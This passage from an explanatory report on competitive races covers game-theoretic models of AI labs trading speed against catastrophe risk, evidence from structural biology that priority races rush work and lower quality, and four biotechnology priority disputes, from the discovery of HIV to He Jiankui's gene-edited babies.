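- The hazard externality: a lab's speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only its own third of the loss. Delay must therefore bring three times the safety benefit before the lab will accept it, which adds 0.5 percentage points.
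- The contest: a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5 points.

A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers H by about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint value, the threshold would be 0.25%, because one of the labs would win the prize however fast they all moved.

| What drives the labs, apart from discounting | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
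|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares in the lower rows are tiny because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a lab that holds back will soon have much more of it. In the baseline, more competitors make each lab hurry more. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, while four would spend 95%, the most the model allows.

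Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. The share of that gap due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

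The order matters because the two forces multiply. With the contest alone, a month of delay loses a lab 2.5% in chances at the prize. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every gain from speed three times the weight, so it treats that 2.5% as 7.5%. Removing either force eliminates most of the racing, so any division of the blame is partly arbitrary, even one that follows the reasonable convention of averaging over the orders.

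The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average. This is largely because of how Gan sets the strength of the contest. Gan assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, calculates how much of that share can be explained by discounting and the hazard externality, and attributes the rest to the contest. When the danger is lower, a weaker contest is enough to make labs use that much.

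To account for the assumed speed, a year's lead has to multiply a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5 in the 75% case, but raise them by only about 12% in the 25% case. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, labs would go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

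The contest is whatever remains after the other two forces, so it would also include any motive that Gan left out. For example, a lab that discounted the future at 2.75% a month, perhaps because it feared running out of money, would choose the same speed even with no prize to win. The 65% and 44% are therefore best read as the role a contest would play if it were strong enough to produce the assumed speed, rather than as measurements of what drives real labs.

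Gan also found that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. Sharing this knowledge would end the contest because no lab could get ahead. It would also remove the hazard externality, because each lab's research would bring forward everyone's gains and everyone's danger in the same proportion. A lab would no longer keep all the benefit of its speed while bearing a third of the risk. The effect would be smaller in practice because publication takes time, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

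### If the prize were only esteem

The prize in Gan's model is commercial, but the algebra also works for a prize of pure credit. A lab gets the commercial prize only if it survives, and esteem is likewise worthless to a lab after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to admire it. Credit would therefore push labs in the same direction as money, though how strongly is an open question.

In the baseline, the prize makes up half of what the industry is worth at the end of the period. If credit made up 5% instead, and a head start helped as much as before, the contest would add 0.75 points to a racing lab's monthly figure instead of 7.5, for a total of 1.5%. That lies between the two middle rows of the table, so labs would spend between 0.33% and 3.1% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be between 12% and 33%. This is more than under a common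 rule but far less than in the assumed race.

In the other models, too, a small prize does less harm. In the five-firm example, if each firm's loss from a disaster is 20 times the prize rather than equal to it, the chance of disaster falls from 29% to under 4%, though each firm still races and expects to be worse off for it. For five teams that know each other's capability, with μ equal to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 22% chance of disaster when the prize gap is 0.1 and an 83% chance when it is 1.

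But a small prize can still create strong pressure if a slight lead is enough to win it. In Gan's model, the pressure on labs that are tied depends on the size of the prize multiplied by how much a head start helps. A prize a tenth as large has the same effect if each month of lead roughly doubles a lab's odds instead of raising them by 8%. Polborn proves a stronger result, that developers abandon all restraint if the contest is decisive enough, however little they value winning compared with avoiding catastrophe. Each step past a rival adds only a little risk and wins nearly the whole prize, and then the rival has the same reason to take the next step. Under a strict priority rule, a lead of one day could be worth as much as a lead of a year. So how sharply credit depends on timing matters as much as how highly labs value it.

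Credit also differs from profit in being mostly relative. When two firms both improve their products, both can earn more, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this shared growth creates the low region, where neither wants to slow down. But only one lab can be first, and reaching a milestone sooner doesn't obviously increase the total esteem available. If a lab gained exactly as much from its own progress as it lost from its rival's, α would equal β and the low region would vanish. Mutual pacing would then be an equilibrium at any level of danger, if each lab could see what the other was doing. The comparison is imperfect because the firms in the model earn a flow of profit that a rival can later erode, whereas a lab keeps its priority even if others catch up. Still, it suggests that labs racing purely for credit would have more reason to welcome a common rule than labs racing for profit.

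The conclusion about open findings fits credit least well. Sharing everything removes the commercial contest because no lab can have a better model than the others. But people can still see which lab made each discovery, so labs that wanted credit could still compete to publish more findings, and sooner. Labs also have to publish to get credit, so wanting it could lead them to do some of the sharing that weakens the commercial contest. Gan's model includes neither effect.

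Finally, labs in these models show restraint only to avoid losses of their own. An accident that hurt only outsiders would leave the winner's prize intact, whether that prize is money or esteem. The risk of such an accident would therefore slow a lab down only if the lab expected to lose its reputation or pay for the damage.

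## How much does being first pay in science, and does the hurry lower quality?

Models of racing assume that finishing first brings a larger reward than finishing second, and models of AI races also assume that faster work is less careful. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have measured both effects in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field suits these measurements because each problem has one right answer. Two teams that solve the same protein should get nearly the same structure, so the main difference between them is often which team finished first.

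### What the runner-up loses

Structural biologists usually work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at crystals of it and analyzing the pattern the X-rays make. Journals require authors to upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before their paper appears. The archive keeps each deposit secret until publication, or for a year if no paper comes out. Its records therefore include teams that finished a structure without knowing that another team had too.

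Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races. They counted a race whenever one team's structure became public while another team had deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein but not yet released it. The team whose structure came out first had scooped the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

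In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, worked on the same enzyme complex. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier and released it two months earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

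Across all the races, 88% of winning teams published, and losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to. Losers were also 20% less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals, and they received 21% fewer citations over five years. They therefore got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in most race models the winner takes everything. Adjusting for differences in team quality, which could affect both who wins and who gets cited, hardly changed the results. The winners' previous records predicted only about 6% more citations than the losers'.

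Most of the citation gap came from which journals published the papers. When Hill and Stein compared winners and losers within the same journal, the gap shrank to 4%. Teams that released their structures within a month of the winner lost no citations on average, while teams eight months behind lost about half. Some of the slower teams may have had weaker projects, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, credit in this field seems to fall gradually as the delay grows, and a lead of a few days is worth much less than it would be under a strict priority rule.

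A team's reputation could matter more than being first. Between teams of similar standing, the team that was first got about 55% of the combined citations. A well-known team that scooped a little-known one got 65%, but a little-known team that scooped a well-known one got only 46%.

Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their other work over the next five years. The loss was 34% for those who had published for seven years or less, and they were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences. The 56/44 split therefore probably understates what a young scientist has at stake. Over ten years the effects were smaller and less certain.

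Teams that learned they had lost before they finished usually didn't rush out what they had. Compared with teams that had already deposited their structures, they took 1.4 years longer, added more structures and wrote more about what the protein does. They could also use the winner's structure to help solve their own. Hill and Stein note that this group leaves out teams that gave up, so those that remained may be unusually determined.

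### Scientists expect to lose more than they do

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who replied estimated their chance of being scooped before publication, and what would happen to their paper if a rival published in *Science* first. The last column of the table covers the projects most like this scenario, in which one team published in a top journal and the other learned soon after depositing that it had been scooped.

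| | Biologists' estimate | All projects | Comparable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives an expected citation loss of about 16% using the biologists' estimates, but only about 1% for comparable projects. The true gap may be smaller, because only 9% of the scientists invited to the survey replied, and some may have counted rivals whose overlap with their work isn't recorded in the archive. The respondents were also partly right to worry about prestige. Scooped projects in the comparable group fell much further in journal rank than scooped projects in general, though less than the respondents expected.

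If citations were the whole reward, this error alone would cause a race in the earlier example of two labs competing for a prize. Biologists estimated that the winner gets 71% of the combined citations, but the actual share is 56%. The labs would jointly choose a discovery rate of 0.27 a year. Competing for a 56/44 split, they would go slower than that, at 0.20, so there would be no race. If they believed the split was 71/29, they would go faster, at 0.35.

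### Why important projects are more rushed

Hill and Stein (2025) studied quality in *Race to the Bottom*. In their model, a scientist who has started a project decides how long to work on it. Quality Q rises with the time m she spends, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The project's value is its quality multiplied by its potential P, which is how much the field wants the answer. The first to publish gets a share W of the credit and the second gets a share L. The scientist thinks there is a chance g that a rival is working on the same problem, and that the rival may have started up to D years before or after her.

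If both would take the same time, she expects to win with probability 1 − g/2, and each extra year of work lowers that chance by g/(2D). With a discount rate r, she should stop when

Q′/Q = r + (g/2D) × (W − L) / S

where S is her expected share of the credit, W(1 − g/2) + Lg/2. The left-hand side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more time. The right-hand side is the cost of that time, which consists of ordinary impatience and the risk of coming second.

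The potential P no longer appears in the condition, so a scientist with no rivals would take as much care over a famous protein as over an obscure one. A project's importance shortens the work only by attracting competitors, which raises g. Hill and Stein therefore predicted that the projects scientists consider most important would be the most hurried and have the lowest quality.

Suppose that quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), where 1 is the best possible, and that r is 0.1 and D is one year.

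| Chance of a rival | Split of credit | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 2.4 years | 0.91 |
| 90% | 56/44, as measured | 1.8 years | 0.83 |
| 90% | 71/29, as the biologists expected | 1.2 years | 0.68 |
| 90% | Winner takes all | 0.7 years | 0.52 |

The second and third rows differ only because of what scientists believe about the split. The numbers are invented, but they show how an exaggerated fear of losing could do more damage than the true loss.

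### What the protein data show

Hill and Stein tested the prediction on 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure of each kind. They estimated potential by predicting how many citations a structure would attract from facts known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. For quality, they combined three measures that the archive calculates or checks itself:

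- how fine the detail in the X-ray data is
- how well the proposed structure fits data held back for testing
- how many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles.

Structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than structures near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, out of nearly two years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

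Hill and Stein found that controlling for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so it doesn't just reflect careless scientists choosing famous proteins.

Their most convincing check uses structural genomics groups, which governments and other funders pay to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. Scientists in these groups have less to gain from priority, and only 19% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83% of other scientists' structures. If important proteins were harder to solve for some hidden reason, these groups should have had trouble with them too.

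For low-potential proteins, scientists who depended on publication and those in genomics groups produced structures of about the same quality. As potential rose, quality fell much faster among those who depended on publication, by an extra 0.4 standard deviations between low- and high-potential proteins. They also sped up by more than four months relative to the genomics groups. This supports the view that competition caused much of the fall in quality. Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate, since the genomics groups may feel some competition too. But the comparison works only if any hidden difficulty affects both groups equally, which isn't certain because the genomics groups tended to choose smaller, less-studied proteins and worked in larger teams.

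The direct evidence from races is weaker. Structures recorded in the archive as part of a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that these records are a poor guide to the threat scientists felt, because many hurry to beat a rival who never appears. They therefore used whether a protein was human as a stand-in for competition, since human proteins attract more rivals. They estimate that the extra competition shortened projects by two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This result depends on human proteins having no other feature that lowers quality.

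But speed doesn't always lower quality. The genomics groups took 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 for the others, and their work was at least as good. They saved much of that time by not writing papers. So the effect of speed on quality depends heavily on which part of the work a team cuts.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project, telling some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. Those expecting a rival planned to take 11 months instead of 17. Their score on a list of six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was only 3.4% lower, though some may have been reluctant to admit they would cut corners. More than 8,000 researchers in ten fields answered the same questions, and in nearly every field they planned to work faster and check less when they expected a rival.

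A rushed, rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug usually takes a more precise one. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure assumes about 19,000 repeats at $80,000 each, and the high one about 55,000 at $160,000.

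The high figure counts every repeated structure, including those that didn't improve on the first, so the lower part of the range seems more plausible as the cost of rushing. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure sooner, but both also leave out any drug delays caused by the lack of a good one.

### The case for the priority rule

The priority rule may still do more good than harm. Its defenders argue that it spreads scientists across different approaches and encourages them to publish promptly.

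Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 in the morning, and an experiment at noon reverses the odds. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch that afternoon. Keeping some chemists on each theory would be wiser, and ambition can bring this about, because a chemist on the less popular theory has fewer colleagues to share the credit with.

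Suppose, for example, that four scientists can each try method A or method B. Method A has a 65% chance of success with three people and 68% with four, while B has a 30% chance with one. If all four choose A, they have a 68% chance of solving the problem. If one moves to B, the chance that at least one method works rises to about 75%. A scientist who wants the prize for herself would move, because her chance of winning rises from 17% as one of four on A to about 20% alone on B, even allowing for the chance that A succeeds first.

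*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses a similar argument to explain why the runner-up gets so little. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so rewarding only the first makes sense. Scientists then put their effort where it is most likely to produce that first success. Weisberg notes in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticized both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. One difficulty is that scientists need to know roughly how many others are trying each approach, and the structural biologists' exaggerated estimates suggest that they often don't.

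The argument about disclosure goes back to Merton's point that scientists have to publish to get credit. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, added a practical reason for rewarding the runner-up little. After the first paper appears, a second team can't easily prove that it would have succeeded without reading that paper. The Protein Data Bank partly solves this problem, since its secret, dated deposits show which teams succeeded independently.

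The defence works best when scientists have several promising methods to choose from, know roughly what others are doing, and get nearly all the value from the first success. Rushing undermines the last condition. If the first structure is too rough for drug design, a better one adds a great deal, yet the team that produces it gets less credit for coming second. About nine in ten structures in structural biology also come from the same X-ray method, which limits the benefit of variety and means that rival teams mostly duplicate each other's work.

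Competition can still help at one stage, growing a good crystal, because that takes luck and several teams are more likely to succeed than one. Once a team has its crystal, Hill and Stein argue, the rest is mostly steady work, and rivals only make the team hurry. Early structural biologists usually left a protein to whoever had crystallized it first, but this custom broke down as the field grew.

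The record on disclosure is mixed too, because the wish for priority also makes scientists secretive until they publish. About 80% of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never shared findings before a journal published them. The genomics groups released their structures much sooner because their funders paid them to. So science can have prompt disclosure without a race for credit if someone pays for it directly.

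### How far this applies to AI labs

Hill and Stein suggest that their results should hold in other fields if researchers agree on which projects matter, if they lose a lot by coming second, and if quality comes from steady effort more than luck. AI labs probably meet the first two conditions when they pursue the same capability. Safety testing fits the third fairly well, since a team with two more months can usually run more tests. We can therefore reasonably expect some rushing there, but the size of the effect among protein scientists is a poor guide to its size at AI labs.

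Scientists rushed even though anyone can look up the quality of a structure in the Protein Data Bank. Outsiders have no comparable score for how carefully an AI lab has tested a model, so a lab that cuts tests may risk less embarrassment than a biologist who deposits a poor structure.

The harm from rushing is very different in structural biology and AI, though. A poor protein structure wastes money and may delay a drug, but another team can usually replace it for about $120,000, and few people are harmed in the meantime. Harm from an AI model may be impossible to undo. Hill and Stein's evidence supports the claims that rewarding people for being first makes them work faster and that working faster can make them less careful, but it has little bearing on whether less care endangers other people.

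AI labs are also companies, while most of the people in these studies were building academic careers. *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1997) contrasted science, which treats knowledge as a public good and rewards priority to encourage disclosure, with technology, which treats it as private property protected by patents and copyrights. A frontier lab does some of both. It has many projects and earns money from customers, so losing one race for credit should hurt it less than it hurts a young biologist with a single big project.

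But a lab's employees have their own careers. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, studied the tension between companies and scientists who want to publish, since open publication can weaken a company's position against its competitors. Researchers' wish for credit might therefore push a lab to announce results sooner, but the executives who set release dates also consider other things. If reputation works as it does among biologists, fame probably wouldn't make a lab care less about coming first. A well-known team of biologists got 65% of the combined citations when it beat a little-known team and 54% when it lost, so it gained about as much from coming first as a team facing an equal did.

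The survey may be the part that matters most for AI. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Lab executives could easily make the same mistake about coming second, because they can see a rival's products but not its unreleased models. If they do, better information about rivals might slow them down without any change in how the world gives credit. But a lab that really would lose most of its customers by coming second would have good reason to keep hurrying, however well informed it was.

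## What did the priority disputes in biotechnology do to speed and safety?

Rushed protein structures waste money but rarely hurt anyone. Four well-known cases in biotechnology had more at stake: the discovery of HIV, the sequencing of the human genome, the patents on CRISPR gene editing, and the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. In all four, people badly wanted to be first. The cases differ in whether that desire made anyone work faster, whether it made the work worse, and whether it put outsiders in danger.

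### The AIDS virus

In May 1983, Luc Montagnier's group at the Institut Pasteur described a virus from a patient with swollen lymph nodes, a common forerunner of AIDS. A year later, Robert Gallo's group at the US National Cancer Institute published four papers showing that such a virus causes AIDS. The group had also found a way to grow the virus in bulk, which a large-scale blood test required. Both institutions applied for patents. Vahlne (2009), in *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses*, notes that neither scientist stood to gain from the patents at the time. If so, the scientists were competing mainly for credit, while their institutions were also competing for millions of dollars in royalties.

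Both groups seem to have hurried. Vahlne, who thinks the Nobel committee was wrong to leave Gallo out, says the French group wrote its 1983 paper hastily, as Montagnier acknowledged, and left errors in the figure captions.

Gallo's hurry to develop an AIDS blood test had larger consequences. According to his lawyer, Joseph Onek, in The Cancer Letter's *HHS 'Investigative Memorandum' Revives Controversy Over AIDS Virus, Royalties* (1994), Mikulas Popovic, who ran the key experiments, wanted to base the test on a strain from a single patient. Gallo pressed for a culture that pooled samples from ten patients, because the single strain was several weeks behind. The virus that grew in the pool was French. Montagnier's institute had sent Gallo's laboratory samples on condition that it didn't use them industrially without permission, and one of them had apparently contaminated the culture. Gallo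 could probably have avoided much of the following decade of accusations by waiting those few weeks.

Onek was defending a client, though, and the weeks mattered for other reasons. People were catching HIV from transfusions, and Gallo (2006), in *A reflection on HIV/AIDS research after 25 years*, lists preventing this as his first reason for treating the test as urgent. A scientist who wanted credit might therefore have made the same choice as one who wanted to save lives.

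The contamination isn't good evidence of carelessness either. Montagnier's laboratory had unknowingly let a fast-growing strain into its own culture before sending it out, and Vahlne reports that at least six other laboratories had the same problem. In 1992, federal investigators found Gallo guilty of misconduct over one sentence in a paper. They found no evidence that he had stolen the virus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Cite Misconduct by U.S. AIDS Researcher* (1992). An appeal panel then cleared Popovic of separate charges and said in its ruling, HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Mikulas Popvic, M.D, DAB No. 1446 (1993)* (1993), that the disputed details did not affect the paper's main conclusions. The investigators dropped their case against Gallo soon afterwards. In 1994, the health department's inspector general still doubted that the pooling experiment had happened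 as Gallo and Popovic described it.

The runner-up's work had considerable value in this case, contrary to the usual argument for giving a runner-up little credit. By Vahlne's figures, the test in Gallo's 1984 papers detected antibodies in 88% of AIDS patients. The first test that Montagnier's group published, a month later, detected them in 38%, and a modified version in 75%. The inspector general's memorandum disputes this ranking, citing government scientists who had told Gallo that the two groups' tests performed about equally well. Whichever test was better, having different evidence from two groups made it easier to convince doctors of the cause of AIDS.

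The dispute did more damage to cooperation. In a chronology, the inspector general accused Gallo of delaying another group's paper, which reported that his virus and the French one were genetically identical. Gallo wrote that the contamination greatly hindered his work, and that lawyers, journalists and politicians then added to the pressure.

Pasteur sued the US government in December 1985. By the following July, the dispute had reached the White House, where Svahn (1986) passed on a warning from Jonas Salk, the polio vaccine pioneer, that President Mitterrand might raise it with President Reagan. In 1987, the two governments agreed to share the patent rights and give 80% of the royalties to a foundation. *X. The Settlement (And Thereafter)*, a chapter of a congressional staff report, describes how each side added the other's scientists to its patent and pretended it had left them off by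 mistake. Only a quarter of the donated money was for AIDS research, and the two sides split the rest equally.

The governments revised the royalty split in Pasteur's favour in 1994. They had no control over the 2008 Nobel Prize, which went to Montagnier and his colleague Françoise Barré-Sinoussi but not to Gallo.

### Did France hold back a rival's blood test?

Delay may have caused the worst harm connected with the HIV dispute. Abbott, an American company, applied to sell its blood test in France on 11 February 1985, and Pasteur's commercial arm applied 17 days later. France approved Pasteur's test on 21 June and Abbott's on 24 July, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission élue spécialement pour son examen* (Jolibois, 1992), a Senate report that argued for a judicial investigation of three former ministers. Testing of all donated blood began on 1 August.

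According to minutes quoted in the report, a health ministry official warned at a government meeting on 9 May that Abbott's test would shut the French test out of the market unless the government protected it. He added that the national laboratory couldn't hold on to Abbott's application much longer without risking a lawsuit.

Le Monde's *Trois ministres en procès* (1999) reports a court expert's estimate that France could have avoided nearly 300 HIV infections in 1985. This figure includes people with haemophilia, many of whom caught the virus from clotting products that the blood service had failed to heat-treat, so late testing could have caused only some of these infections. France had also made its blood supply unusually dangerous by collecting blood in prisons.

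The delay had other causes too. A specialist at the national laboratory thought Abbott had tested too few samples and noted a false positive rate of 3%. Ministries objected to the cost of testing, about 200 million francs. Pasteur had offered to supply its own test from 15 April, two months before France approved it, so protecting that test can't explain the whole delay. The ministers denied favouring Pasteur. In 1999, a special court acquitted two of them, including the former prime minister Laurent Fabius, and convicted the third without punishing him (CBS News, *Guilty Verdict In Blood Scandal*).

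If the accusation was even partly right, commercial rivalry endangered the public by delaying a safety measure. The models of AI races leave out this possibility, because competitors in them can only speed up or slow down their own work. The rivals in this case were also competing for a national market rather than for credit, so it is weak evidence about what scientists will do to be first.

### The human genome

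The genome contest provides better evidence that a rival can speed up research. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in about three years and sell access to its data. Within months, the public project moved its deadline up to 2003, and it later decided to complete a rough draft by the spring of 2000. Faster sequencing machines helped both sides, but the timing suggests that Celera was a large part of the reason the public project sped up.

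The leaders of the public project hurried both for credit and to keep the genome free for everyone to use. They put their data online within a day, so once they had sequenced a gene, Celera could no longer control access to it. A reform that changed only who got the credit would have left this second reason to hurry in place.

On 26 June 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the public project, announced their drafts of the human genome together at the White House. Most of the rush was already over by then, and scientists from the two sides kept arguing about how much Celera had relied on public data. The rush lowered the quality of the first drafts, which both had many gaps. The gaps put nobody in physical danger, and the public project completed a much better version in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

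Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured a less visible harm from the contest. Celera restricted the use of about 1,700 genes that it had sequenced first, until the public project resequenced each one, up to two years later. Williams explains that such rights could, in theory, hinder later research by making permission more expensive, or encourage it by giving the rights holder a reason to make sure the gene was well used.

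Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced over the same period, counting later publications and genetic tests. She also followed Celera's genes before and after they became freely available. Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended. Williams found that the two groups of genes had looked similar beforehand, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because Celera's genes were less promising.

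Her estimate compares Celera's genes with the same genes in the public domain and takes the date of sequencing as given, so it doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If Celera's challenge brought the whole genome forward by two years, that benefit applied to every gene, and the loss to only a small minority. The race may well have done more good than harm.

### The CRISPR patents

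Bacteria use a system called CRISPR to cut up the DNA of viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In June 2012, Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and Emmanuelle Charpentier published a way to make it cut chosen stretches of DNA in a test tube. In January 2013, Feng Zhang's group at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts reported editing human and mouse cells with it, and several other groups published similar results within weeks.

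With so many groups at nearly the same stage, removing any one of them would probably have delayed gene editing very little. Each still had a strong reason to rush to publish. The Lithuanian biochemist Virginijus Šikšnys submitted a paper on the same method two months before Doudna and Charpentier submitted theirs, but a journal rejected it and it came out after theirs. Doudna and Charpentier shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry without him.

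Both sides in the dispute over patents on using CRISPR in eukaryotic cells, the kind that plants and animals have, had applied under an old American rule that favoured the first to invent. The patent office therefore had to decide who had the idea first and who first made it work, and in 2022 it decided for the Broad Institute. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025) reports that an appeals court set this decision aside because the patent office had wrongly required the California side to show that its inventors knew the method would work. The court held that a definite idea was enough if a skilled person could carry it out without extensive experimentation.

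On 26 March 2026, the patent office reconsidered the evidence and again ruled for the Broad. Wilson Sonsini's *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026) notes that related cases involving two companies, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, are still on hold, and that settling who owns the rights could take several more years.

The long CRISPR patent dispute has cost a great deal in legal fees and left companies unsure whom to pay, but it has not stopped them from developing treatments. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease, after clinical trials. Its makers already had rights from Charpentier and also bought a licence to the Broad's patents. There is little sign that the contest over priority made the treatment less safe, and winning the patent would not have let anyone skip the trials.

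### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The most direct danger to people in these four cases came from an experiment by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that many strains of HIV use to enter cells.

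The children's fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics can already prevent a father from passing it on by washing his sperm. The edit could therefore protect the children only against catching HIV later in life, and there are much safer ways to do that. CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and neither twin received exactly the natural mutation known to protect against HIV. Nobody has publicly reported that the children are ill, so the known harm is a risk they never agreed to and could pass on to their own children.

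He Jiankui clearly did not take proper care. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in January 2019 that investigators had found forged ethics documents. He had also arranged for other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from this kind of fertility treatment. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

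Several facts suggest that He Jiankui wanted to be first. MIT Technology Review reported that in his application for ethics approval, he wrote of standing out in an increasingly competitive field and predicted that the work would surpass in vitro fertilization, whose inventor had won a Nobel Prize. He had a publicist, and he prepared videos for the public before any journal had accepted a paper. He told the Associated Press that he felt responsible for setting an example as well as for being first. The investigators and the court concluded that he had acted for fame and profit.

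That official conclusion deserves some caution, because the court tried him in private and the Chinese authorities had reason to blame one man's vanity instead of weak supervision. He also had business interests in genetics, and he said, perhaps sincerely, that he wanted to help families who faced discrimination because of HIV. But he kept the experiment secret and then ran a publicity campaign, which fits a desire for credit better than a desire for profit alone, since a company hoping to sell the procedure would have gained little from provoking regulators so openly. The wish to be first probably contributed to the experiment, though nobody can say whether he would have gone ahead without it.

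It is less clear that He Jiankui was racing anyone. Other groups had edited human embryos in the laboratory, but no known rival was about to start a pregnancy. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had declared that doing so would be irresponsible until they had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Because other scientists held back, anyone willing to ignore that declaration could still be first. This differs from the patent-race models, in which competitors hurry because others are close behind. It also shows that voluntary restraint does least to stop the person who most wants to stand out.

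If he expected credit, he badly misjudged his colleagues. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and his university dismissed him. That reaction should discourage imitators, but it came too late to protect the children.

### What kept most of the harm small

These cases suggest that fighting over a result is different from taking a risk to get it. Gallo and Montagnier, the two genome projects and the CRISPR laboratories fought mainly over who would own or get credit for useful work. They lost money and goodwill, and sometimes treated one another unfairly. Their rivalry plausibly harmed the public only in the French delay, for which officials and a company were responsible. He Jiankui's experiment, by contrast, was dangerous in itself. Four famous cases can't show how common each kind is, especially since people remember the disputes that went badly.

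Biotechnology also has protections that are weaker in AI, the most important of which is approval before sale. A laboratory that wins a race for a medicine still has to test it in patients and convince a regulator, so skipping a safety test to save a month usually gains it nothing. Frontier labs generally have no comparable duty to prove in trials that a model is safe before they release it, so a lab that cuts its testing by a month may be able to launch a month earlier. Governments can misuse approval to protect a favourite, however, as the French case shows.

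Ethics review gives people outside a research team the power to stop an experiment before it starts. He Jiankui evaded it by deception, which suggests that an honest review would have been an obstacle. AI labs have internal reviewers, but they usually work for the company that wants to launch the model.

Biologists can also often inspect a disputed result years later. According to Vahlne, investigators went through a 13-foot-high pile of records from Gallo's laboratory and spent about 10,000 hours on interviews. Scientists could settle the virus's origin because both laboratories had kept samples that others could sequence. In the CRISPR case, the patent office could examine the inventors' notebooks and emails. Outsiders usually have much less to examine at an AI lab.

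Inspection is slow even where it works. Montagnier's group published its paper in 1983, but Gallo did not concede until 1991 that his virus was the French one. That was soon enough to correct the history and redistribute the royalties, but it would have been too late to prevent an accident.

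## Do patents and trade secrets make frontier labs race?

Most of the newer frontier labs file very few patents and protect their best methods mainly by keeping them secret, so they are probably not racing for patents. The laboratories that developed CRISPR, by contrast, have spent years fighting over them. Secrecy can also make a lab hurry, though for a different reason than patents do.

### Patents, secrets and the cost of waiting

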